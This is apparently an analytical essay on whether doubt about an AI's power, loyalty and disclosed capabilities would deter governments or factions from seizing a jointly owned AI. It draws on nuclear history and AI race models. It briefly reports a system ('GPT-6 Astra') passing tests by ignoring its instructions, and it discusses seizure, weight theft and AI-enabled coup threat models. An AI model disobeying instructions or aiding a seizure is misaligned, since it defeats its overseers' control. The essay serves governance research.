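The early arsenal may have been even weaker than these figures suggest. In the spring of 1947, the US probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Shortly after the war, the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949 or 466 until 1952.

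Two readers in Grace's online group disagreed about whether so few bombs could have let the US dominate the world. One thought the US might have managed it by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. The other replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that losing a few more cities would only have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.

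An American leader who knew the numbers in 1947 therefore had good reason to doubt that the bomb would win a war, but few people knew them. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" The passage is reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer.

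The secrecy extended to the military's own analysts. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which estimated how far Soviet armies could advance in a war, could not account for American atomic attacks because nobody had told it their timing, scale or likely effect. People who didn't know the size of the arsenal could easily have imagined it much larger than it was, and in 1947, at least, knowing the true number would have given them more reason for restraint.

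### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked what an atomic offensive would achieve. Harmon's committee, with two officers each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, made the first systematic attempt to answer. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which American bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days.

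Harmon and colleagues expected the plan to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently, and to kill up to 2.7 million people. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its leaders to lose their hold on the country. The bombing would probably make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight, because it would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers.

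The bombing would also not stop the Soviet army from advancing rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken later, mainly because the attacks would badly damage the oil industry and leave the troops short of fuel.

These estimates assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target. The committee's instructions excluded the question of how many bombers would get through, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff were studying separately. If a third of the bombs had failed to arrive and the damage had fallen in proportion, the industrial loss would have been only 20 to 27%.

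The officers' doubts about dominance were well documented, but they did not make the officers cautious. They concluded that the bomb was the only means of rapidly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and that the advantages of using it early in a war would be "transcending". They recommended every reasonable effort to prepare for prompt delivery of as many bombs as possible. The stockpile was already growing fast, and by 1952 it had reached 841 bombs.

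The officers thought that d, in the earlier calculation, was too low and proposed to raise it. Someone thinking of seizing an AI system could likewise stay in the project and help improve the system until the doubt had shrunk. Such doubt might postpone a seizure without preventing it.

The report also came too late to explain most of the restraint. The Secretary of Defense asked for it more than three years after Hiroshima, and the Joint Chiefs were still revising their covering memorandum in late July 1949, a month before the Soviet test. The Trojan plan assumed that Soviet aggression had already forced the United States into war, so the committee was not asking whether to start one.

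### The case for preventive war

Several people who knew a lot about atomic weapons wanted to use them first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a classified memo from April 1948, when the US had at most 50 bombs. In it, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini, strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy you. According to Dialogue Review, civilian supporters included the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

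In December 1947, the board that evaluated the Bikini tests advised that the US must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs marked this advice for President Harry Truman's attention and noted that adopting it was a political decision. Truman did not adopt it. When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force removed him from his post.

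Gentile attributes the failure of the idea partly to American leaders' uncertainty about what would justify such a war, not about whether they would win it. It was unclear, for example, whether hostile Soviet declarations were enough, or whether a Soviet bomb would be. Many Americans also believed their country should never strike first. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, though Gentile warns that Truman read later ideas about deterrence back into these years.

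The best evidence that doubt about winning mattered is the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret 1950 review of American strategy. It considers preventive war as one of four possible policies and rejects it, first on military grounds. Atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet forces could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. In the long war that followed, much of what the US wanted to protect in Western Europe would be destroyed.

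The second reason is moral and political. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, even more people abroad would doubt that the war was just, and the US would struggle to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. The council introduced these objections with "Apart from this" and wrote that they ruled out any attack except to counter a blow already on its way. So these objections would apparently have been enough even if the military case had been weaker.

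The military doubt was also partly a fear of punishment, because the Soviet army could retaliate against Western Europe for an attack on Moscow. The US was also the richest country in the world in 1945 and had a good deal to lose, so its S was high for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

A cleaner test would need a period when American leaders were confident of winning and had no retaliation to fear, because doubt could not then explain their holding back. There was no such period. While the US had a monopoly, it had too few bombs to be confident, and by the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union was building its own. The record shows at most that doubt made preventive war harder to recommend to people who already disliked it, and doubt did little to restrain those who favoured it.

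### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine had the opposite problem to the early US, with plenty of warheads but no independent means of launching them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, the world's third-largest strategic arsenal. It also left thousands of shorter-range weapons, which went to Russia within months.

For a short time, the new states formally shared control of the Soviet strategic nuclear weapons through a joint command. The Russian president was supposed to decide on their use in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where the weapons outside Russia were based, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had missile factories and excellent engineers, and a common estimate is that it would have needed 12 to 18 months to gain independent control, but it lacked the facilities to maintain the warheads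 for long after that.

Ukraine finished giving up its nuclear weapons in 1996, the same year as Belarus and a year after Kazakhstan, according to USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have*.

The missing codes were only one reason Ukraine gave up the warheads. It had declared in 1990, before independence, that it meant to be free of nuclear weapons, and the Chernobyl disaster had made many Ukrainians hostile to anything nuclear. Its economy was collapsing, and Washington and Moscow pressed it hard. In return for the warheads, it received fuel for its power stations, financial help, and assurances from the US, the UK and Russia that they would respect its borders.

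Some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep the weapons, or at least to get more in exchange for them, and Ukraine's lack of control over them probably weakened their bargaining position. Suppose Kyiv had thought it had a 30% chance of turning the warheads into a working arsenal before Russia or an economic crisis stopped it. On the earlier scale of 0 to 1, a settlement worth 0.35 would have been enough. If it had held the codes and put its chance at 90%, it would have asked for far more. Doubt seems to have worked together with payment here, by making a smaller offer attractive.

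That bargain also depended on the settlement's promises being kept. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, and again on a much larger scale in 2022, despite its assurances. A state that remembers this may value any promised share less and so be more willing to take the whole.

### Locks on weapons stationed with allies

The US worried that someone might seize its nuclear weapons. By 1960 it had placed many of them in Europe, some on the aircraft and missiles of its allies, where a few American guards might be all that prevented an allied government from taking one. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The locks, called permissive action links, stopped anyone from arming a weapon without a code that the Americans controlled. Later versions could disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

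An ally that seized a locked bomb would expect it not to work, so the lock worked much more by preventing use than by creating doubt. The bomb would still have value, because a government with good physicists could in principle take it apart and use the nuclear material in a new one, but this would take time, and the US would notice.

No ally has seized an American nuclear weapon, but this is weak evidence that the locks deter seizure. The allies depended on the US for their defence and would have lost that protection by stealing a weapon. They also hosted American weapons before the locks existed and did not seize those.

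Encrypted AI weights would resemble a locked bomb, except that a thief who defeated the bomb's lock would gain one bomb, or the material for one, while a thief who decrypted the weights could run as many copies of the AI as the available computers allowed.

### A plan that expected seizure

In the first year after World War II, American officials considered the possible seizure of a jointly owned technology. A committee under Dean Acheson, then the second most senior official in the State Department, studied how to control atomic energy internationally. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, wrote a plan, which Acheson (1946) sent to the Secretary of State that March.

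*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejects a ban on atomic weapons alone, even with inspections, as too weak. It proposes an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations to own and run everything that could lead directly to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that made fissile material. Countries could do the safer work themselves, such as most research and running certain power reactors, under licence from the Authority.

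Lilienthal's group did not think the Authority could defend the plants from the countries they were in, since a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. The group therefore proposed to distribute plants and stockpiles so that no country had a strategic advantage. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs.

The Authority would also keep its stocks of dangerous material as small as practical, and treat or dilute the material where possible so that it could not be used directly in a bomb. As a result, the group estimated, a country that seized the Authority's plants would need a year or more to make enough weapons to significantly affect a war, and the seizure itself would give warning in the meantime.

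Suppose that five countries each host one plant, and that a converted plant can make one bomb a month. One country seizes its plant, and the other four respond by seizing theirs a month later. When the first country has 12 bombs, each of the others has 11, so it has gained almost nothing and has made enemies of four countries that together have 44.

Lilienthal's group tried to replace doubt with near certainty, so this arrangement does not depend on the seizer being unsure. The group wanted every government to know that a seizure would bring no immediate advantage, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* attaches the utmost importance to danger signals that are "clear, simple, and vivid".

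### Why critics wanted more than a warning

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought a warning was of little use without a sure punishment, so he added a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto penalties for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the amended plan because, according to Dialogue Review, Stalin expected the US and its allies to outvote him. Baruch's rule would also have added little in practice, since punishing a great power that had seized its plants would probably have meant war, and a country ready to fight would hardly need a voting rule to do so.

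The transition was another problem. The existing plants were all in America, and the balance would take years to create. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassures American readers that if the plan broke down in the meantime, the US would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." This was a serious flaw for the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its mines and accept international control while its main rival could still abandon the plan and keep its lead in atomic weapons.

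In 1950 the National Security Council worried about what would happen after the alarm. If everyone gave up atomic weapons, the Soviet Union would still have its large army and could attack Western Europe. The US would then be at war without its most important weapon and racing to rebuild it. Equal plants would not make up for unequal armies. During the year it took to make bombs, the stronger army might also capture its neighbours' plants, because the token guards could not stop it.

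The council also thought that initiative and surprise would be a very great advantage at the start of an atomic war, and that a closed police state could best exploit them. A democracy might spend the first weeks after a seizure debating what the signal meant. In the five-plant example, if the others delayed six months instead of one, each would have six bombs to the seizer's 12.

Nobody tested the plan, so it provides reasoning about seizure but no evidence of how a host country would have behaved. Still, its critics mostly accepted that spreading the plants would reduce the gain from seizing one, but doubted that the victims would use their warning well.

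### Where the comparison breaks

A bomb has no aims of its own. An American president who ordered an atomic attack had to wonder whether the bombers would get through and whether the Soviet Union would surrender, but not whether the bombs would change sides. Ukraine's missing codes and the American locks could stop a weapon from working for the wrong owner, but they could not make it pretend to work and then act against that owner later. The nuclear cases are therefore evidence about doubt over dominance and about inability to use a weapon, but not about whether doubt over an AI's loyalty would deter anyone. Doubt over loyalty may well be the stronger of the two doubts.

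Unlike a stolen plant, a seized AI might also improve itself. In the example above, the seizer's one-month head start was worth one bomb, and it mattered less as the stockpiles grew. If a seized AI could double its capability every month, the same head start would keep the seizer twice as capable as its rivals for as long as the doubling lasted. If AI research compounds like this, equal shares at the moment of seizure would not guarantee equality a year later, and the warning period would help the seizer more than anyone else.

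Seizing an AI may raise a weaker alarm than seizing a uranium plant, where occupying soldiers are hard to overlook. If a faction copied the weights and left the original in place, the other members might not notice until after the period in which they were supposed to respond.

A seized AI's power is probably more uncertain than the bomb's was, which favours deterrence. Harmon's committee knew how many bombs the plan required, what each could destroy, and roughly where the Soviet factories were. Even so, its report of some 270 pages called its view of the Soviet will to fight an informed opinion on a controversial matter. A government assessing a superintelligent AI would have no comparable figures to start from, and no earlier use like the bombing of Hiroshima to show what such an AI could do.

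## Does openness about capabilities make a seizure more likely?

A shared project could supply some of those missing figures by testing its AI regularly and publishing the results. Whether this would encourage a seizure depends mainly on what the would-be seizer believed before seeing them.

Good results may tempt a member that was holding back because it doubted the AI's power, but poor results may dissuade one that was about to seize the AI.

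### Why the starting estimate matters

In the running example, the chance of dominance (d) is 0.7 and the chance of loyalty (L) is 0.6, so the gamble is worth 0.42. The member holds back because sharing (S) is worth 0.5. Now suppose the project announces a test of the system's power.

Imagine 30 equally likely cases. The system is strong enough for dominance in 21 of them, which is what a d of 0.7 means. It passes the test in 20 cases and is strong enough in 18 of those. It fails in the other 10, although it is strong enough in three of them. A pass therefore raises d to 18/20, or 0.9, and a fail lowers it to 3/10, or 0.3. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, stays where it was:

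(2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.7

The same is true of any test, as long as the member reasons consistently. If the member expected the results to raise its estimate on average, it would already have a reason to raise that estimate.

The member's decision can still change. After a pass, the gamble is worth 0.54 and the member seizes the system. After a fail, it is worth 0.18 and the member goes on sharing. The test raises the chance of a seizure from zero to two thirds. It could not have lowered the chance, because the member would not have attempted a seizure without it.

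The chance of a seizure after disclosure, q, can be at most 0.84 here. The member seizes only if the gamble looks worth at least 0.5, so those cases contribute at least 0.5 × q to the average value of the gamble, which must stay at 0.42. Therefore q cannot exceed 0.42/0.5. It reaches this limit only if the results leave d just above 0.83 most of the time and at zero otherwise.

If the member starts with d at 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.54 and the member intends to seize the system. Suppose a test will raise d to 1.0 with probability 0.8 or lower it to 0.5 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.9. The member goes ahead if d rises, since the gamble is then worth 0.6, but holds back if d falls, since it is then worth only 0.3. Disclosure therefore cuts the chance of a seizure from 1 to 0.8. A differently designed test could cut it to 0.4, but no lower.

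This test also prevents the seizures that are most likely to fail. It lowers the chance of a failed seizure from 46% to 32%, but the chance of a successful one only from 54% to 48%. Everyone benefits from avoiding failed seizures, since some would involve an AI that nobody controls.

If L is only 0.45, test results about the AI's power make no difference, because no d is high enough to justify a seizure.

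A test may also change L or S. If the system passed by ignoring its instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of its simulated attacks, the member might raise d to 0.9 but lower L to 0.55, making the gamble worth just under 0.5. A strong result could also make sharing more attractive, because a more capable AI has more to offer every member. If S rose to 0.55 when d rose to 0.9, the member would still hold back.

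### Routine tests and a changing system

Most published results would probably change d very little, because ordinary benchmarks are poor predictors of whether a system could dominate a prepared rival. If a result could only raise d from 0.7 to 0.75 or lower it to 0.65, the gamble would be worth 0.45 or 0.39, and the member would hold back either way.

A long series of small results could still make a seizure more likely. Suppose the project revealed the truth about its system in many small steps, and the member acted as soon as d passed 0.83. The chance of a seizure would be close to the limit of 84%. If the project revealed the whole truth at once, the member would act only if the system really was strong enough, which has a 70% chance. Gradual disclosure would therefore cause more seizures, including some that the member would have decided against if it had waited.

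A patient member, however, would wait if it expected to learn more soon. For a member that starts with d at 0.9, seizing the system today is worth 0.54. Waiting for the test and then deciding is worth 0.58 on average, because the member avoids a bad gamble when the result is poor. An announced test could therefore delay a seizure that the member had already decided on. This works only if the member thinks that it could still take the system next month and that the other members won't use the same results to prepare.

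The average also stays the same only if the system isn't changing. An AI under development normally gets stronger, and a member can expect this without seeing any results. Suppose d is 0.7 this year and would be 0.9 next year without tests. Secrecy would then only delay the seizure by a year. Testing this year might bring the seizure forward, while testing next year might prevent it.

### When the member is wrong about the system

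Two people with different beliefs will expect different results from the same test. The member may be sure that the test won't change its estimate on average, while a better-informed engineer can predict which way the estimate will move.

Suppose the member puts d at 0.9 because it has heard exaggerated stories about the AI, while engineers who know the system put it at 0.5. In the test that could raise d to 1.0, a strong system passes about 89% of the time and a weak one never does. The member therefore puts the chance of a pass at 80%, and the engineers put it at 44%. By the engineers' estimate, disclosure would more than halve the chance of a seizure. People who overestimated the secret American arsenal in 1947 were in a position similar to the member's.

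Openness is more dangerous if the member makes the opposite mistake and puts d too low. If the member put d at 0.7 and the engineers had good grounds for 0.9, the engineers would expect the system to pass the original test with a probability of 0.79, while the member would expect two thirds. The member would probably learn that it had been too cautious.

Members may also start on different sides of their thresholds. The US has a lot to lose, so it might hold back even with d at 0.7. A small founder that has 1.9% of the equity and values shares linearly might be willing to act with d at only 0.05. Suppose the project publishes results showing that the AI is extremely powerful, but only with a data centre that only the US has. The US might then raise its d to 0.9 and decide to seize the system, while the small founder might lower its d to 0.01 and give up the idea.

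### A race in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known argument that information about AI capabilities can be dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

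The teams also have a level of enmity, which determines how much they mind losing. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to build a working AI as to build one itself, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. The teams may know nobody's capability, including their own. Each may know only its own. Or everyone may know everyone's. With two teams, enmity at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

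| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 |
| Only their own | 1/3 |
| Everyone's | 5/12 |

When the teams know nothing about capabilities, neither gains by reducing safety. Suppose both start with full safety and one reduces its safety by one percentage point. This raises its chance of winning by half a point, because capabilities are spread over a range of 2. But it adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

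When each team knows its own capability, weaker teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. In this example, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and if it wins, its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows how far ahead of its rival it is. At enmity 1, the rival gains nothing from the leader's success, so it may abandon all precautions to catch up. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than the gap between their capabilities.

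| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |

Publishing capabilities therefore makes a close race much more dangerous and an uneven one safer. With these settings, exactly half of all possible races become safer. The average gap is two thirds, the same as the average safety level of a winner that knows only its own capability. Public information raises the average risk only because a team's safety has a maximum. A leader with a gap of 1.5 is no safer than a leader with a gap of 1, so the wide gaps do not fully make up for the narrow ones.

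The ranking also depends on enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. If µ is 2, the risk is again slightly higher when everything is public, at 23% against 19%. Members of a joint project presumably have less enmity towards one another than rivals do, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

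This is a model of cutting corners in a race. The actors in it don't own any system jointly and can't take one from each other, so the fractions above don't measure how often members would seize a shared AI. Self-interested actors in the model can be worse off when they all know more, which makes the suspected paradox more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

In the race, a leader that learns it is far ahead can slow down and take precautions. In a joint project, learning that the shared system is far ahead of any outside it could instead make seizure more attractive, because whoever took the system would have no close competitor.

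### When a lead does not guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume instead that a lead makes winning more likely but not certain. They model two states developing a dangerous military technology, and include a number for how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning.

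Suppose one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's.

| Decisiveness | Chance that the state with the higher score wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 6 | 77% |
| 20 | 98% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public has two opposing effects. Some states discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less. Others discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety in order to win. In the example they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part in who wins, so reducing safety improves a state's chances too little to make even close rivals eager to do it.

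In the later model, as in the earlier one, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, are at least as safe as teams that know only their own. But states usually have some idea of what they can do, so the more realistic choice is between keeping that information private and making it public. Making it public is often safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet Union, which was only slightly ahead of the US, publicly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik. The US had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and had not made speed a priority in its own. After the launch it did, and it put up a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and built six bombs without starting a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states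 without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and do not try to catch up.

The fourth case shows the danger of claims that nobody can check. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built missiles rapidly in response. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable figures might have prevented much of the build-up.

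These cases show that both effects can occur, but not which is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of wide or narrow gap and public or private information. South Africa's bomb and Sputnik also differed in many other ways. Whether a wide gap lowers the risk is disputed too. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

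For a shared project, decisiveness corresponds to the size of the lead needed for dominance. The smaller the lead needed, the more each published result would matter to someone seeking to seize the AI.

### The effect of a sharp threshold

In *Racing to the Precipice*, full information is dangerous largely because a tiny change in a score can turn certain defeat into certain victory. A leader with a close rival will therefore accept a large risk of disaster for a very small increase in its score. A more gradual change from defeat to victory would reduce the reward for taking risks. In reality, the change is probably much more gradual, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second may still make a lot of money.

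*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online post, adds that a developer might prefer an enemy's victory to an accident that produces an unfriendly AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such a developer's enmity would be below 1. The developer might then decide that the extra chance of winning was not worth the loss of safety.

The calculation about seizure also has a sharp threshold. The member holds back if the gamble is worth 0.49 and acts if it is worth 0.51, so one test could raise the chance of a seizure from zero to two thirds. But real governments hesitate, argue and change their leaders, and the other members cannot know exactly where the threshold lies.

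Suppose the other members think S could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. If the gamble is worth 0.42, they would put the chance of a seizure at 30%, because the member acts only if S is below 0.42. The two tests from the earlier examples then have much smaller effects.

| Starting d and possible results | Chance of a seizure if S is known to be 0.5 | Chance of a seizure if S is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
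|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.9 or 0.3 | Rises from 0 to 67% | Rises from 30% to 40% |
| 0.9, then 1.0 or 0.5 | Falls from 100% to 80% | Stays at 60% |

Uncertainty about the threshold therefore weakens both the case against openness and the claim that openness can prevent a seizure. In general, disclosure makes a seizure more likely if the chance of one rises at an increasing rate as the gamble improves, and less likely if it rises at a decreasing rate. If the chance rose in a straight line, the effects of good and bad results would cancel out.

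For a member far below its threshold, the rise is usually getting steeper. A government that thinks a seizure is absurd can't become much less likely to attempt one, but it could become more likely to. The paradox is therefore most plausible for members that have barely considered a seizure and least plausible for those already tempted.

### What insiders already know

The calculations so far assume that the member learns nothing until the project publishes its results. In practice, whoever runs the project would usually see them first. Under Forethought's plan, the US would have day-to-day control, and some managers and engineers would know the system better than any government would.

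In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count transparency about capabilities among the safeguards against a coup. When capabilities are secret, only insiders know what the AI can do. A small group could discover that its AI had become capable enough for a takeover while the people who might stop the group still thought of the AI as a useful research assistant.

In the earlier example, d rises from 0.7 to 0.9 if the system passes the test. Suppose only the US sees the result. It will seize the system after a pass, so the chance of a seizure is already two thirds. Publishing the result doesn't change what the US knows, but it lets the other founders see that the system may have become worth taking. They might then check their kill switches, guard their parts of the key and refuse to approve new data centres in the US.

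If these precautions lowered the US's chance of physically taking the system from 100% to 90%, the gamble would be worth 0.49 instead of 0.54, and the US would hold back. Alternatively, the others could make their threats of punishment more credible. An expected loss of about 9% of the prize's value after a failed seizure would be enough to deter the US. In this example, openness reduces the chance of a seizure from two thirds to zero.

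If the US knew nothing before publication and the others did nothing afterwards, the same announcement would raise the chance of a seizure from zero to two thirds. Much of the disagreement about openness is therefore about whether the likely seizer already has the information and whether the others would use it.

The members best able to seize the system are also the most likely to have seen the results already, which favours openness. A faction of managers that had written the public report would learn almost nothing from it. A small founder with no access to the laboratories would learn more, but it would have much more trouble taking the system.

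However, a government can have information without paying attention to it. A president whose officials had read every technical report might still consider AI a minor issue until a public demonstration made it impossible to ignore. A spectacular demonstration of the shared AI could affect a government that had been content with its share much as Sputnik affected the Americans.

The other members may also fail to act on the warning. Critics raised this fear in 1946, when American officials proposed jointly owned atomic plants. Publishing a report on the AI's power takes a day, but nine governments might need several months to agree on a response. A seizer that needed only two weeks would benefit from anything new it learned from the report.

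### Openness about what?

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates openness about an AI's capabilities from openness about its code, the science behind it, its safety methods and its owners' goals. He writes mostly about companies and research groups, but also considers whether a government might take over a leading project.

Bostrom thinks that openness about capabilities could make a government more likely to intervene, because it would see more easily when and where it had to do so to keep control. This is close to the fear that disclosure invites a seizure. Publication matters most for outsiders that start with little information, like the government in his example. He also sees benefits in letting society prepare and invest in safety when the risks are greatest, and calls the overall effect mixed.

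Openness about the science and source code could have the opposite effect. If many groups in several countries can already build similar systems, a government that takes over one project gains less. In the running example, publishing the code could lower d for every member, because a seizer would no longer have a large lead in software.

Bostrom calls openness about safety methods unambiguously good, provided it does not reveal too much else. Outside researchers may be especially useful because developers get less objective feedback about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, and so can deceive themselves about it more easily. But results about whether a particular AI obeys its owner could tempt a seizer. If d is 0.7 and a test will move L from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, the gamble will be worth either 0.56 or 0.28, and the chance of a seizure rises from zero to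 one half. For a shared project, publishing a method for finding hidden aims is less risky than publishing proof that its own AI would follow anyone's orders.

Openness about goals and governance mainly affects S. If members can see that the project intends to share its benefits and has rules that make this likely, each has more to lose by breaking away. Bostrom argues that people who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. He adds that openness is a weak promise to share if the project can easily reverse it. A member that expected the project to become secret just before superintelligence arrived would have little reason to value its share more today.

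Publishing the code makes the shared system less worth seizing, but it can also take away the time its members need to make it safe. Bostrom supposes that an AI needs six months of extra work on its controls after everything else is ready. A project whose code is public may have many competitors close behind, and at least one of them may be willing to go ahead without the controls.

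## When does doubt provoke a seizure instead of preventing it?

A member that doubts the AI may also doubt its partners. If several members could seize the system, each has to guess what the others will do. A member with poor odds of success may still attempt a seizure because waiting looks even worse.

### Fear that another member will act first

A share has value only while the project lasts. Let r be the chance that another member seizes the system first and leaves everyone else with nothing. Sharing is then worth S × (1 − r). In the running example, S is 0.5 and the member's own seizure is worth 0.42, so it should seize if

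0.42 > 0.5 × (1 − r)

This is true whenever r is above 16%. A rumour about a partner's plans could therefore reverse the decision, even if the member had learned nothing new about the AI. The threshold is higher for members with more to lose. If the US valued its 52% share by the square root, as in the earlier example, r would have to exceed 42%.

These figures are for the case where any attempt by another member succeeds. If the others also have only a 42% chance of success, and their failures leave the project intact, r would have to exceed 38%. But some failures would be as bad for bystanders as a success, because they would leave an AI that nobody controls. If half of the failures were this bad, r would have to exceed about 23%.

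Doubt about one's own advantage restrains a person from attempting a seizure. Doubt about another member's advantage can alarm someone who would otherwise have ignored the danger, because even a modest chance of living under that member's rule is frightening. It may also reassure someone who had assumed that the other member would succeed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes a chapter by Karl Mueller on attacks against AI projects. He suggests that China's leaders might see no need to attack American projects, and might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company.

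The economist Thomas Schelling thought that fears of this kind could reinforce each other. One side fears an attack, the other realises this and fears a pre-emptive attack, and so on until somebody acts. Fearon notes that Robert Powell disputed this, arguing that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Fearon adds that talking should solve the problem if each side wants to attack only when the other is about to.

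Talking helps less when attacking first is a real advantage. In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave him alone than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help either, because a gunslinger who is shot will not survive to deal with the other again.

In Fearon's model, a stable split exists only if the advantage of going first is smaller than what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Suppose two equal members value a share of the project in proportion to its size, and fighting would lose each of them the equivalent of 10% of the project, whether it wins or not. If whichever goes first has a 70% chance of winning, each will want at least 60% of the project, which they can't both have. If going first gives only a 55% chance, each will settle for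 45%, and an equal split is stable. Fearon doubts that many wars begin only because striking first is so valuable. He finds that European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage mainly makes other causes of war more dangerous, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

In Forethought's plan, the US would have half the computing power, so it would have little reason to fear a seizure by New Zealand. New Zealand would have more reason to fear the US, but probably couldn't seize the system first. A pre-emptive seizure is a bigger danger in a project with two or three members of similar strength.

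A frightened member may also break the system instead of seizing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any state's bid for sole dominance with sabotage, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under Forethought's plan, the founders could do much the same with their kill switches. Doubt about the AI does little to prevent this, because a saboteur doesn't need dominance or an obedient AI.

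### The most optimistic member decides

Even a member who doesn't fear the others may misjudge the gamble. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take a step that affects them all. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because it happens whenever the most optimistic of them favours it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a parallel from auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

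Would-be seizers are hardly altruists, but the arithmetic is the same. If each of nine members has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a seizure worthwhile, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

The figure depends on how many members could act on the mistake and on whether they tend to make it together.

| Members able to seize | Source of their mistakes | Chance that at least one wrongly decides to seize |
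|---|---|---|
| One | Its own judgement | 5% |
| Two | Separate judgements | 10% |
| Nine | Separate judgements | 37% |
| Nine | Half from a shared report, half from separate judgements | 22% |
| Nine | Entirely from a shared report | 5% |

Shared evaluations make a mistaken seizure less likely, even if no member becomes better at judging the AI. However, if the shared report is wrong, all nine members will be wrong at once. Several might then try to seize the system in the same week, and each would know that its partners had read the same report.

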